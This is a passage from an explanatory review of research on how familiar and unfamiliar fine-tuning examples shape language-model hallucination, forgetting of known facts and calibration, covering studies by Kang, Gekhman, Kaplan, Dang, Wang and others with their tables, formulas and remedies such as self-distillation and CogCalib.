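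With a reward of 0 for abstaining, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 60%, so the builder can make the model more or less cautious by changing the rewards. But this kind of reward doesn't encourage the model to spread its probability across the answers. If all four letters are equally likely to be right, always choosing B has the same expected reward as choosing at random. The argument that the blind guess is well spread therefore applies to SFT but not to reinforcement learning.

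Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, when they trained some to judge whether an answer was correct. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers tended to accept unfamiliar answers, including false ones, while one whose unfamiliar examples were all incorrect tended to reject unfamiliar answers.

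Writing new SFT targets by hand is laborious for long answers, because each target should keep the facts the model knows and omit the rest. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, on short biographies and on the premises of books and films. A reward model split each answer into facts and judged each one, adding 2 for a true fact and subtracting 3 for a false one.

The experiment compared two reward models, both built on Llama 2 7B. The standard one was trained on labelled answers written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Some of those answers were true but unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The conservative one was trained on answers written by Llama 2 7B itself. That model's answers to unfamiliar questions were mostly wrong, so the conservative reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

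Kang and colleagues report the average share of facts that were true:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on sentences from Wikipedia | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative model produced far fewer false facts than the SFT model and at least as many true ones, though its answers were less detailed. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model invented a town for the setting, while the conservative model said only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

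The comparison shows that unfamiliar examples also matter when training a reward model. It is weaker evidence about how to choose SFT targets, because Kang and colleagues did not test SFT on targets with the unfamiliar facts removed.

### What the fallback does to calibration

Kang and colleagues measured the models' predictions and error rates but did not report calibration. The derivation still has some implications for calibration.

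The first MMLU model gives each letter a 25% probability on a completely unfamiliar question. If the correct letters are evenly spread, whichever letter it picks is right about 25% of the time, so its token probabilities are calibrated. The prediction is of little use as an answer, but the user can see from the probabilities that the model is guessing.

The second MMLU model would be less well calibrated on the same questions. It gives B and C 50% each, although each is right only about 25% of the time, so its confidence is 25 percentage points too high. The blind guess is calibrated only if the answers to unfamiliar test questions follow the same distribution as the unfamiliar training targets. A similar problem would arise if nearly all the obscure yes-or-no questions in a training set had the answer "yes". The model would learn to answer "yes" to obscure questions with high confidence.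 Checking the balance of answers among the unfamiliar examples, separately from the rest, is an easy precaution.

On TriviaQA, the same mechanism produces false statements. An unfamiliar question usually has many possible answers, so a model guessing blindly gives each one a low probability, and its answers vary across repeated samples. But the target answers in the unfamiliar training examples were all stated without hedging, so the model's responses are too. As in the earlier bridge example, the probabilities can be calibrated while the wording is badly overconfident.

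Kang and colleagues recorded only whether the TriviaQA responses were correct, wrong or abstentions, so the spread of probability there is predicted by the theory but was not measured. An earlier abstract of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* called the fallback a "hedged" prediction. The word describes the probabilities, but the text of the response would not express any uncertainty.

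Replacing the unfamiliar targets with "I don't know" trains the model to express its uncertainty in words, but the model then answers fewer questions. Under the rule used for TriviaQA, a question that the base model answers correctly in five of 12 attempts gets an "I don't know" target, so training discourages an answer that had about a 42% chance of being right.

### Where the account may fail

The main weakness is the assumption that the model cannot learn the unfamiliar answers, when with enough training it can. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model mainly learned the question-and-answer format. It then memorised the unknown facts, eventually answering about 95% of those training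 questions correctly, but lost some facts it had known before.

Once a model has memorised its unfamiliar training examples, it can lower its loss on them without guessing blindly. Its answers to unfamiliar questions should therefore resemble a blind guess more closely after a short training run than after a long one.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) shows what may happen to calibration at that point. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and other details. The model first learned how common each answer was for each type of detail. Its loss then stayed for some time at the level of an ideal model that has these frequencies but no information about any individual. At that level, the model guesses blindly about the person but fits its guess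 to the type of detail requested. The same probably happens in fine-tuning, since even a model with no relevant knowledge can detect when the answer should be a year.

Once the model began to learn about individuals, its predictions about people it had never seen became overconfident. Its loss on them rose above that of a blind guess based on the overall frequencies. It was still less confident about these people than about those in its training data, so its confidence remained somewhat informative.

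If fine-tuning works the same way, a model may be calibrated on unfamiliar questions early in training and lose that calibration as it memorises. The earlier result came from a model of about 44 million parameters trained only on artificial text, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives data builders a reason to check calibration at several points during training, using questions about people and things that are not in the data.

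A second limit is that Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same collections as the training questions. They did this to separate unfamiliar facts from unfamiliar kinds of question, so their experiments do not show whether a model that learns to abstain on trivia will also abstain on unfamiliar medical questions.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give some reason for doubt. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option, and tested them on topics left out of training. On arithmetic, where the new topics closely resembled the old ones, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions, where the topics differed more, its predictions correlated less with accuracy (0.81) than with consistency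 (0.94), meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. The model therefore overrated itself on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

This evidence is indirect, because predicting one's own accuracy is different from learning when to abstain. But it suggests that the hypothesis may not hold when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, a case the TriviaQA score does not separate from varied wrong answers. The model then has a strong link to a false answer instead of no link, so it may answer confidently even after training to abstain, especially on topics far from its training data.

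The range of models is also narrow. Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments with SFT and reinforcement learning on Mistral 7B and found the same pattern, but both base models are from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. All the experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Larger models store more knowledge, so fewer examples in a given dataset will be unfamiliar to them. They might also memorise the unfamiliar examples that remain sooner, which would shorten the period in which a blind guess is useful.

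The later studies test parts of the account on newer models but do not repeat the original comparison of training sets. Some model builders already apply this account. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built mainly for Tamil, cites Kang and colleagues as one reason to provide new facts through tool calls and supplied passages instead of teaching them through SFT targets.

Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account covers only completely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. A model may know that a bridge is Victorian without knowing its opening date. Its answer will then presumably reflect both what it knows and the fallback, but the hypothesis does not specify how much each contributes.

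The hypothesis also makes no prediction for a training set with no unfamiliar examples, because the formula then has nothing to sum over. Training on such a set does not directly teach the model any reply to an unfamiliar question. The model might keep the base model's uncertainty or copy the confident style of the familiar answers. Deleting every unfamiliar example therefore removes a source of bad guesses, but also the examples that could have taught the model a better reply.

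## What learning unknown facts does to known ones

Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar training examples shape a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. Such examples can also make the model fail on questions it used to answer correctly. Most later work on this effect builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 short factual questions covering 12 relations, or kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which country a place is in. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share of examples that SliCK, their sampling probe, had labelled Unknown. The test questions covered the same relations, but the training data did not contain their answers.

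Every model got nearly all of the Unknown test questions wrong, so differences in score between fine-tuned models came almost entirely from questions that the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues call a wrong answer to one of these questions a hallucination. This definition is narrower than the usual one, and it applies whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it but no longer produces it.

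### Early stopping and filtering

Each model trained for 50 passes through its data, by which point it answered every training question correctly. Its accuracy on a separate development set had peaked after five to ten passes. Early stopping means using the version of the model from that peak.

The models' accuracy on new questions peaked when they had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Their accuracy fell as training continued and they learned the rest.

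A larger share of unknown examples lowered accuracy at every length of training. But each unknown example took the place of a known one that might have helped, so this alone doesn't show that unknown examples do harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the unknown examples from each training set, without replacing them, and trained on the rest.

With early stopping, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, models trained on the full sets did clearly worse than those trained only on the known examples from those sets, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. Long training on known examples alone reduced performance very little.

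In this experiment, unknown examples did little harm until the model learned them. Early stopping protected accuracy about as well as filtering, and it requires no probe. But Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

### Estimating the damage

Gekhman and colleagues recorded after every pass how many known and unknown examples each model had learned, then fitted a straight line to its test accuracy:

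accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. A linear function of K and U accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

If half of the training set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half has an estimated accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, the estimate falls to 36.4%. The measured accuracy with such a set was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. The estimates are therefore more than two points too low, but the estimated and measured drops are both about 4.2 points.

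The coefficients are correlational, and models learn unknown examples late, so the −8.3 could be an effect of long training in general. That is unlikely, because long training did little harm in the filtering comparison when the unknown examples were removed.

Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven relations that were absent from the training data. The effect was smaller than on relations in the training data, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3, and a largest drop of about 6 points compared with 14. Learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge to support the answer.

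### The most certain facts are not the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it is safest to train only on facts the model is sure of. They built training sets of equal size from each SliCK category, plus one with the natural mix of categories.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
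| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown examples, which the base model gets right with some prompts but not others, gave the best result, mostly because the model did better on MaybeKnown test questions. With early stopping, it answered 69.9% of these correctly, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples. Training on less certain facts seems to help a model recall other facts of that kind. Keeping only the most certain facts therefore results in fewer correct answers.

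The natural mix did just as well with early stopping, so the training set needs only to include some MaybeKnown examples.

WeaklyKnown examples were also harmful in long training, although SliCK counts them as known. After 50 passes, they had lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 73.5%. A filter that removes only Unknown examples would not prevent this damage.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

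In a last experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used a training set of half known and half unknown questions, but changed the targets for the unknown ones to "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original targets answered every question and got 43.0% right.

These two accuracies have different denominators. As a share of all test questions, the relabelled model's correct answers come to 0.587 × 0.618, or about 36.3%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

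| Targets for unknown questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers but also reduced correct answers by 6.7 points. It also made long training less harmful, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

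This is a large reduction in false statements, but it is weak evidence about calibration. The relabelled model still got 38% of its answers wrong, and it stated the wrong answers as flatly as the correct ones. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure its confidence.

All these results come from one model and short questions. The two later studies that test them most directly use smaller open models and also try to find out why learning new facts does damage.

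### The loss in newer models

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts and measured its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93% early in training, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them. The small model's accuracy fell by about 21 points from its starting level on held-out MaybeKnown facts, which are less certain, compared with 13 points on HighlyKnown facts.

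The pattern was reversed for WeaklyKnown facts. The small model answered about 16% of them correctly before training, about 14% after training on the full mixture, and only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Like the result for MaybeKnown training data, this suggests that very strict filtering can make a model's weaker knowledge harder to recall.

The effect of such losses on calibration depends on how confident the model is in its new wrong answers. If its confidence on the damaged facts falls along with its accuracy, it may stay calibrated. If it gives the wrong country as confidently as it used to give the right one, it becomes overconfident on subjects where it was once reliable. Kaplan and colleagues measured only accuracy.

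### Imitation, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The first, Schulman's, is that a model trained on answers it does not know learns to guess. The damage should then be similar whatever the new facts are about. The second is that a model has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones. In that case, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect known facts broadly. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts whose internal representations resemble its own.

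To compare the explanations, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the set of countries and the training procedure were the same for both kinds, and the model learned all of the new facts in every case.

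Learning a million new facts with name-like places reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points. Learning facts with identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many the model learned. Limited capacity can't explain this difference, because the model stored a million facts in both cases. The simple version of the imitation account can't explain it either, because both groups of facts were equally unknown.

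The loss changed little when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels. It remained between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

They then tested whether the damage grew gradually with similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented places and of real cities, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

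| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The amount a model forgets closely tracks how similar the new subjects are to the old ones. This is strong evidence that similarity affects forgetting, at least for places and countries.

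It does not fully exclude imitation. An identifier looks nothing like a city name, so the model could learn to guess about identifiers while still answering questions about cities from memory. The habit of guessing might also spread more easily to subjects that resemble the training examples. Examining the wrong answers could help separate the two explanations. Under interference, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries assigned to the most similar invented names, whereas under imitation it should give countries in proportion to how often they appeared as answers.

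### How one fact can overwrite another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's knowledge as an associative memory, which works as follows:

1. The model represents each subject, such as Milan, as a list of numbers called a key.
2. The memory turns a key into a score for each possible answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.
3. Training on a new fact changes the memory so that the new subject's key gives a higher score to the new answer.
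4. Every other key now produces slightly different scores too. For keys of equal length, the change equals the change for the new subject multiplied by the overlap between the two keys, measured by cosine similarity.

Suppose that a model, when asked which country Milan is in, scores Italy one point above Greece. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece's score by three points relative to Italy's for Bergadena. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.5, Greece also gains 1.5 points for Milan, and the model answers Greece. If they overlap by only 0.1, Greece gains 0.3 points and the model still answers Italy.

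When a model learns many facts, their effects on Milan push in different directions and partly cancel out. The size of the remaining disturbance depends on S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the new keys. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m is the original gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's, η is the learning rate and d is the number of values in a key. Forgetting becomes more likely as the overlap or the learning rate rises, and less likely as the gap widens. A fact that the model only just got right should therefore be among the first to go, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

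The formula explains the order of the results in the table, but inserting the measured similarities directly gives a wrong prediction. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places give an S of at most 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, yet they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the 0.45 reflects features common to all of the model's representations, and one would need to subtract these first. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

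Measurements of the model's internal representations give more direct evidence of interference. During training on name-like places, the representations of held-out real places drifted by about 11% from their original directions. During training on identifiers, the drift stopped at about 5%, which all the models reached while learning the question format.

### Attention to the subject of the question

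*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies how models read the question and adds a second possible mechanism. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them through further pre-training, then used half of those people as known training examples and the other half as test cases. The remaining 1,000 stayed unknown to the model.

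The researchers fine-tuned one model only on questions about known people. For each of four other models, they replaced the examples for one attribute, such as the person's major, with questions about unknown people. On the test people, accuracy fell by more than half for that attribute but only slightly for the other three. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell by roughly 10–30%. When they repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about three quarters.

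Dang and colleagues also found that a small number of unknown examples did much more harm when they were the only examples of an attribute than when known examples of the same attribute remained in the data. Checking only the overall share of unknown examples could therefore miss a small group of questions that are all unknown.

The large loss appeared after a single pass through the data, which seems to conflict with the finding that early stopping makes unknown examples harmless. Two features of the design may explain part of the difference. The test facts had been added to the model recently, so they may have been easier to disturb than facts from its original pre-training. Replacing all the known examples of an attribute with unknown ones also removes useful practice, and the study does not separate this effect from that of adding unknown facts, whereas the filtering comparison does.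 The pattern recurred with real facts, though the average loss was smaller, at 37%.

To look for a mechanism, Dang and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. When models that had learned unknown facts began an answer, they gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Accuracy tended to fall more when attention to the name fell more.

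They then added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to what it was before training. This substantially reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions, which is better evidence of a causal role for attention than the correlation is. On the Wikidata questions, however, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further, so the penalty did not work simply by restoring attention to names.

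If a model relies more on the words around a name, the damage should spread to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues tested this with questions that required some reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year was an odd number. After training on unknown people, accuracy fell by 26% on the same question. They then rewrote the test questions:

| Test question compared with the training question | Drop in accuracy |
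|---|---|
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9% |

The wording of the question mattered far more than its meaning. The second row includes asking whether the birth year was even, which changes only one word but reverses the meaning.

Shared wording alone does not explain the experiment with invented places, where random identifiers did not cause a large loss even though they appeared in exactly the same question as the real cities. Similar names alone also cannot explain why the damage in the biography experiment spread unevenly across the four attributes, since the same test people appeared in each. Wording and name similarity may work together, because a model's representation of a name also reflects the words before it. Two names in similarly worded questions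 would then have more similar keys.

### What interference leaves unexplained

The interference experiments concern facts that the model used to know. Kaplan and colleagues did not examine how their models answered questions about facts the models had never known, so imitation may still explain the behaviour on those questions. Interference between stored facts would not explain why Kang and colleagues' models learned to reply "I don't know" specifically to unfamiliar questions.

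The relabelling result fits both accounts. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" removes the new facts that could interfere with old ones, and it also stops training from rewarding guesses.

The wording of the targets may also contribute. *MixSD* (2026) attributes forgetting to targets to which the base model assigns low probability, arguing that learning them requires disruptive changes to its weights. The researchers taught three Qwen3 models invented facts and tested the models on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Ordinary SFT reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 72.2 to 46.1. The researchers then had the model write its own targets, choosing at random whether to generate each token with or without the fact in context. With an even mix, the model still recalled 97% of the new facts and scored 72.4.

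This explanation fits general abilities better than stored facts. In the experiment with invented places, random labels must have been much less probable than real countries, yet they caused about as much forgetting. Improbable targets may therefore disrupt how a model reasons and writes, while overlap between subjects determines which facts it loses.

### Lost facts may still be in the model

A model that no longer answers a question may still store the answer. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts, one after another. When the training data for each fact only repeated it, the model ended up answering just 1% of the questions about earlier facts. In the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, a plain statement of that fact still retained a median of 69% of its original gain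 in log-probability.

Forgetting depended on how the model learned later facts. In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. Accuracy on the first fact was 38 points higher when they taught the later ten through varied restatements, questions and implications than when they repeated each one. The facts were the same in both cases, so overlap between subjects cannot be the only influence on forgetting. The model had just learned these facts, however, and knowledge from pre-training may behave differently.

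Dang and colleagues found that a model can also recover lost knowledge. They trained a model on questions about unknown people, then on a small set about known people, equal to 20% of the data. Accuracy on the test people rose almost to the level of a model that had seen only known examples. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The final examples did not include the test people, and they helped even with an attribute they did not cover. This suggests that unknown facts had disrupted the model's recall without erasing what it knew.

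### Limiting the damage

If the new facts have no value, one option is to restrict which weights can change. A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and are thought to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their small model, and it learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts.

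Self-distillation is designed for cases where the model should learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as a teacher. They then trained on all the facts with a second term in the loss:

loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model)

The KL term, averaged over the tokens of the training examples, penalises the model for moving away from the teacher's probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

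| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary SFT without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers is a less dependable way to prevent forgetting than it appears from the table. It did not work in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, where Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the weight matrices in those layers. Variants of the small model that learned more new facts were less accurate on known ones, whichever weights were trained. The benefit seems to come from not learning the new facts, which a builder could also achieve by deleting them from the fine-tuning data.

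Self-distillation worked better, keeping the two larger models at about 95% on held-out facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights, including LoRA and a penalty on distance from the original weights, left the small model at 80% to 83%.

Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit. The benefit seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities of the plausible answers. Token-based confidence depends on these same probabilities, so self-distillation might also help preserve calibration, though these experiments have not shown that it does.

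Kaplan and colleagues also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. They measured response quality by how often a judge model rated the response above a reference answer, and factual knowledge with 229 questions that the base model reliably answered correctly.

| Training | Preferred responses, after four passes | Known facts answered, after five passes |
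|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The differences are small for a test of this size. After ordinary SFT, the model answered about six fewer questions correctly than the base model, and repeated quality scores for the same model varied by a point or two.

Ordinary SFT reached 86.9% on the factual questions after its third pass, slightly above the final score of either remedy, then fell to 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping after three passes would have protected the model's knowledge without changing the data or the loss. But response quality was highest after the fourth pass, so a builder who used it to decide when to stop would have missed the peak in factual accuracy.

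## Whether familiar data makes a model overconfident

The case for removing unknown facts rests mainly on counts of wrong answers, not on measurements of calibration. Wang and colleagues measured calibration and found that fine-tuning on known examples damaged it, while unknown examples helped.

They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science. They kept only the questions that SliCK labelled HighlyKnown or Unknown and built six training sets of equal size, with the share of HighlyKnown questions rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option.

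The ECE rose with the share of known examples, both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two datasets that the model had not trained on, ARC-Challenge (harder school science) and MathQA. Replacing even one fifth of the unknown examples with known ones made calibration worse. Accuracy showed no consistent trend.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and in Llama3-8B when they trained all of its weights instead of using LoRA. They also found it when they trained on MathQA and on medical exam questions that they had rewritten to require free-text answers. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or dataset, although they tested only instruction-tuned models with at most 13 billion parameters.

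### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops

Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy and confidence during training to see how the gap between them develops. On known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. On unknown examples, the two rose together, so the gap stayed small.

The model trained on known examples ended up averaging over 85% confidence on both its right and its wrong answers, so its confidence was less useful for judging which answers to trust. At step 600, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.77 after training on known examples and 0.85 after training on unknown ones.

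Wang and colleagues suggest that known examples already fit the model's predictions, so it quickly becomes more confident in those predictions, whereas unknown examples require it to change them. The way they selected the examples may also contribute to overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80% of the questions in a dataset, always with 80% confidence. If it is then fine-tuned only on the questions it got right, every target agrees with its choice, so greater confidence always lowers the training loss. The model may approach 100% confidence while still getting only 80% of new questions right.

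Training a model only on questions it gets wrong has the opposite effect. Every target contradicts the model's choice, so training reduces its confidence in choices of that kind. This fits the argument by Nakkiran and colleagues that cross-entropy training promotes calibration on questions like those in the training data. A set of questions selected because the model already knows the answers does not resemble the questions it will face later.

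Data selection can't be the only cause of the overconfidence, because the model was also overconfident after Wang and colleagues trained it on the full OpenBookQA training set, with an accuracy of 84.8% and an ECE of 11.2 percentage points. Some of that overconfidence may have been present before training, and some may come from memorisation, since a model that has memorised its training answers can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

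### What "unknown" means when there are four options

The label "Unknown" means something different for multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right about a quarter of the time, so it would almost certainly get at least one of SliCK's 170 attempts right. Even an option with only a 6% probability would have a roughly even chance of appearing at least once in 160 independent samples at SliCK's temperature of 0.5.

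The Unknown questions in OpenBookQA must therefore mostly be ones on which the model consistently picks a wrong option. Training on them corrects confident mistakes, which is an obvious way to reduce overconfidence. An Unknown question about an obscure person's birthplace is different, because the model's wrong answers may be scattered over dozens of towns, with no confident mistake to correct.

The experiment with free-text medical answers at least partly avoids this problem, and the ECE still rose with the share of known examples. But its confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which also depends on wording. Unknown answers may use less predictable wording, so it is unclear how much of the effect is about facts rather than wording.

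### Deleting known examples is not a reliable fix

Wang and colleagues tested whether removing known examples from full training sets would reduce overconfidence, with inconsistent results. Removing 25% of the known examples improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

Unlike the mixture experiment, deleting known examples shrinks the training set as well as changing its composition. The best amount to delete may depend on how many known examples a dataset contains and how long the model trains. Accuracy improved as Wang and colleagues removed known examples, so deletion did not trade accuracy for calibration in these tests. A builder would still have to try deletion to learn how it affects calibration.

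### Penalising confidence only on known examples

Wang and colleagues instead propose CogCalib, which keeps every example but changes the loss for the known ones. It uses their likelihood probe to sort the examples during training:

1. After brief training on the task's format, the method fits the probe's threshold, t.
2. At each training step, an example counts as known if the negative log-likelihood of its target is at or below t.
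3. Known examples receive the ordinary loss plus a penalty for high confidence. Unknown examples receive only the ordinary loss.
4. The method refits t at regular intervals, for example after each pass through the data.

The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + α × penalty, if −log p(target | question) ≤ t

loss = cross-entropy, otherwise

where α sets the strength of the penalty. One option is to reward entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more widely. For example, a model that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others has an entropy of 0.17. At 85% and 5% each, the entropy is 0.59. The penalty can also be label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target's probability to other tokens, or a variant that acts only when the gap between the model's scores exceeds a set margin.

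The table gives results for Llama3-8B with the label-smoothing version. In the first five rows, the training and test questions come from the same dataset. In the other rows, the model trained on HotpotQA and then answered multiple-choice questions from other datasets. HotpotQA contains open questions that require combining several facts. Physics, economics, health and law are subjects from MMLU. ECE is in percentage points.

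| Training data | Test data | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, CogCalib | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 2.5 | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| WinoGrande, small | WinoGrande | 20.5 | 8.9 | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| WinoGrande, medium | WinoGrande | 14.8 | 4.1 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| BoolQ | BoolQ | 9.5 | 2.0 | 90.1% | 90.2% |
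| HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | 12.7 | 5.4 | 59.2% | 67.0% |
| HotpotQA | ARC-Challenge | 15.9 | 4.2 | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA | Physics | 22.9 | 11.5 | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| HotpotQA | Economics | 18.4 | 7.9 | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| HotpotQA | Health | 20.0 | 8.9 | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| HotpotQA | Law | 28.8 | 15.1 | 52.3% | 51.3% |

CogCalib reduced the ECE by about half or more in every row and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The model was still badly calibrated on law, where its ECE of 15 points was higher than that of ordinary SFT on OpenBookQA.

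The improvement also carried over to new subjects better than temperature scaling did, a standard correction that divides a trained model's output scores by a constant chosen on held-out questions. When Wang and colleagues chose the constant using HotpotQA, the ECE on ARC-Challenge rose from 15.9 to 37.9.

Applying the penalty selectively helped protect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied it to every example, or to the same number of examples chosen at random, accuracy fell. In a separate test with 1,000 medical questions, penalising confidence on unknown examples consistently reduced accuracy on other subjects, while penalising it on known examples had little effect.

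These results make CogCalib a promising remedy for overconfidence, but they are weaker evidence that known data causes it. A penalty on confidence should reduce the ECE of an overconfident model whatever made it overconfident. CogCalib also starts to count unknown examples as known once the model memorises them, so it increasingly penalises confidence on anything the model has learned.

The entropy version is also sensitive to the strength of the penalty. On ARC-Challenge, a strength of 0.1 gave an ECE of 7.2, but strengths of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125 all gave ECEs above 15, close to the 16.5 for ordinary SFT. The margin version improved more steadily as the penalty grew. The results for other models mostly agree. However, the out-of-domain results printed for Mistral-7B are identical to those for Llama2-13B, so one set must be a mistake.

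### Confidence that rises whether or not the answer improves

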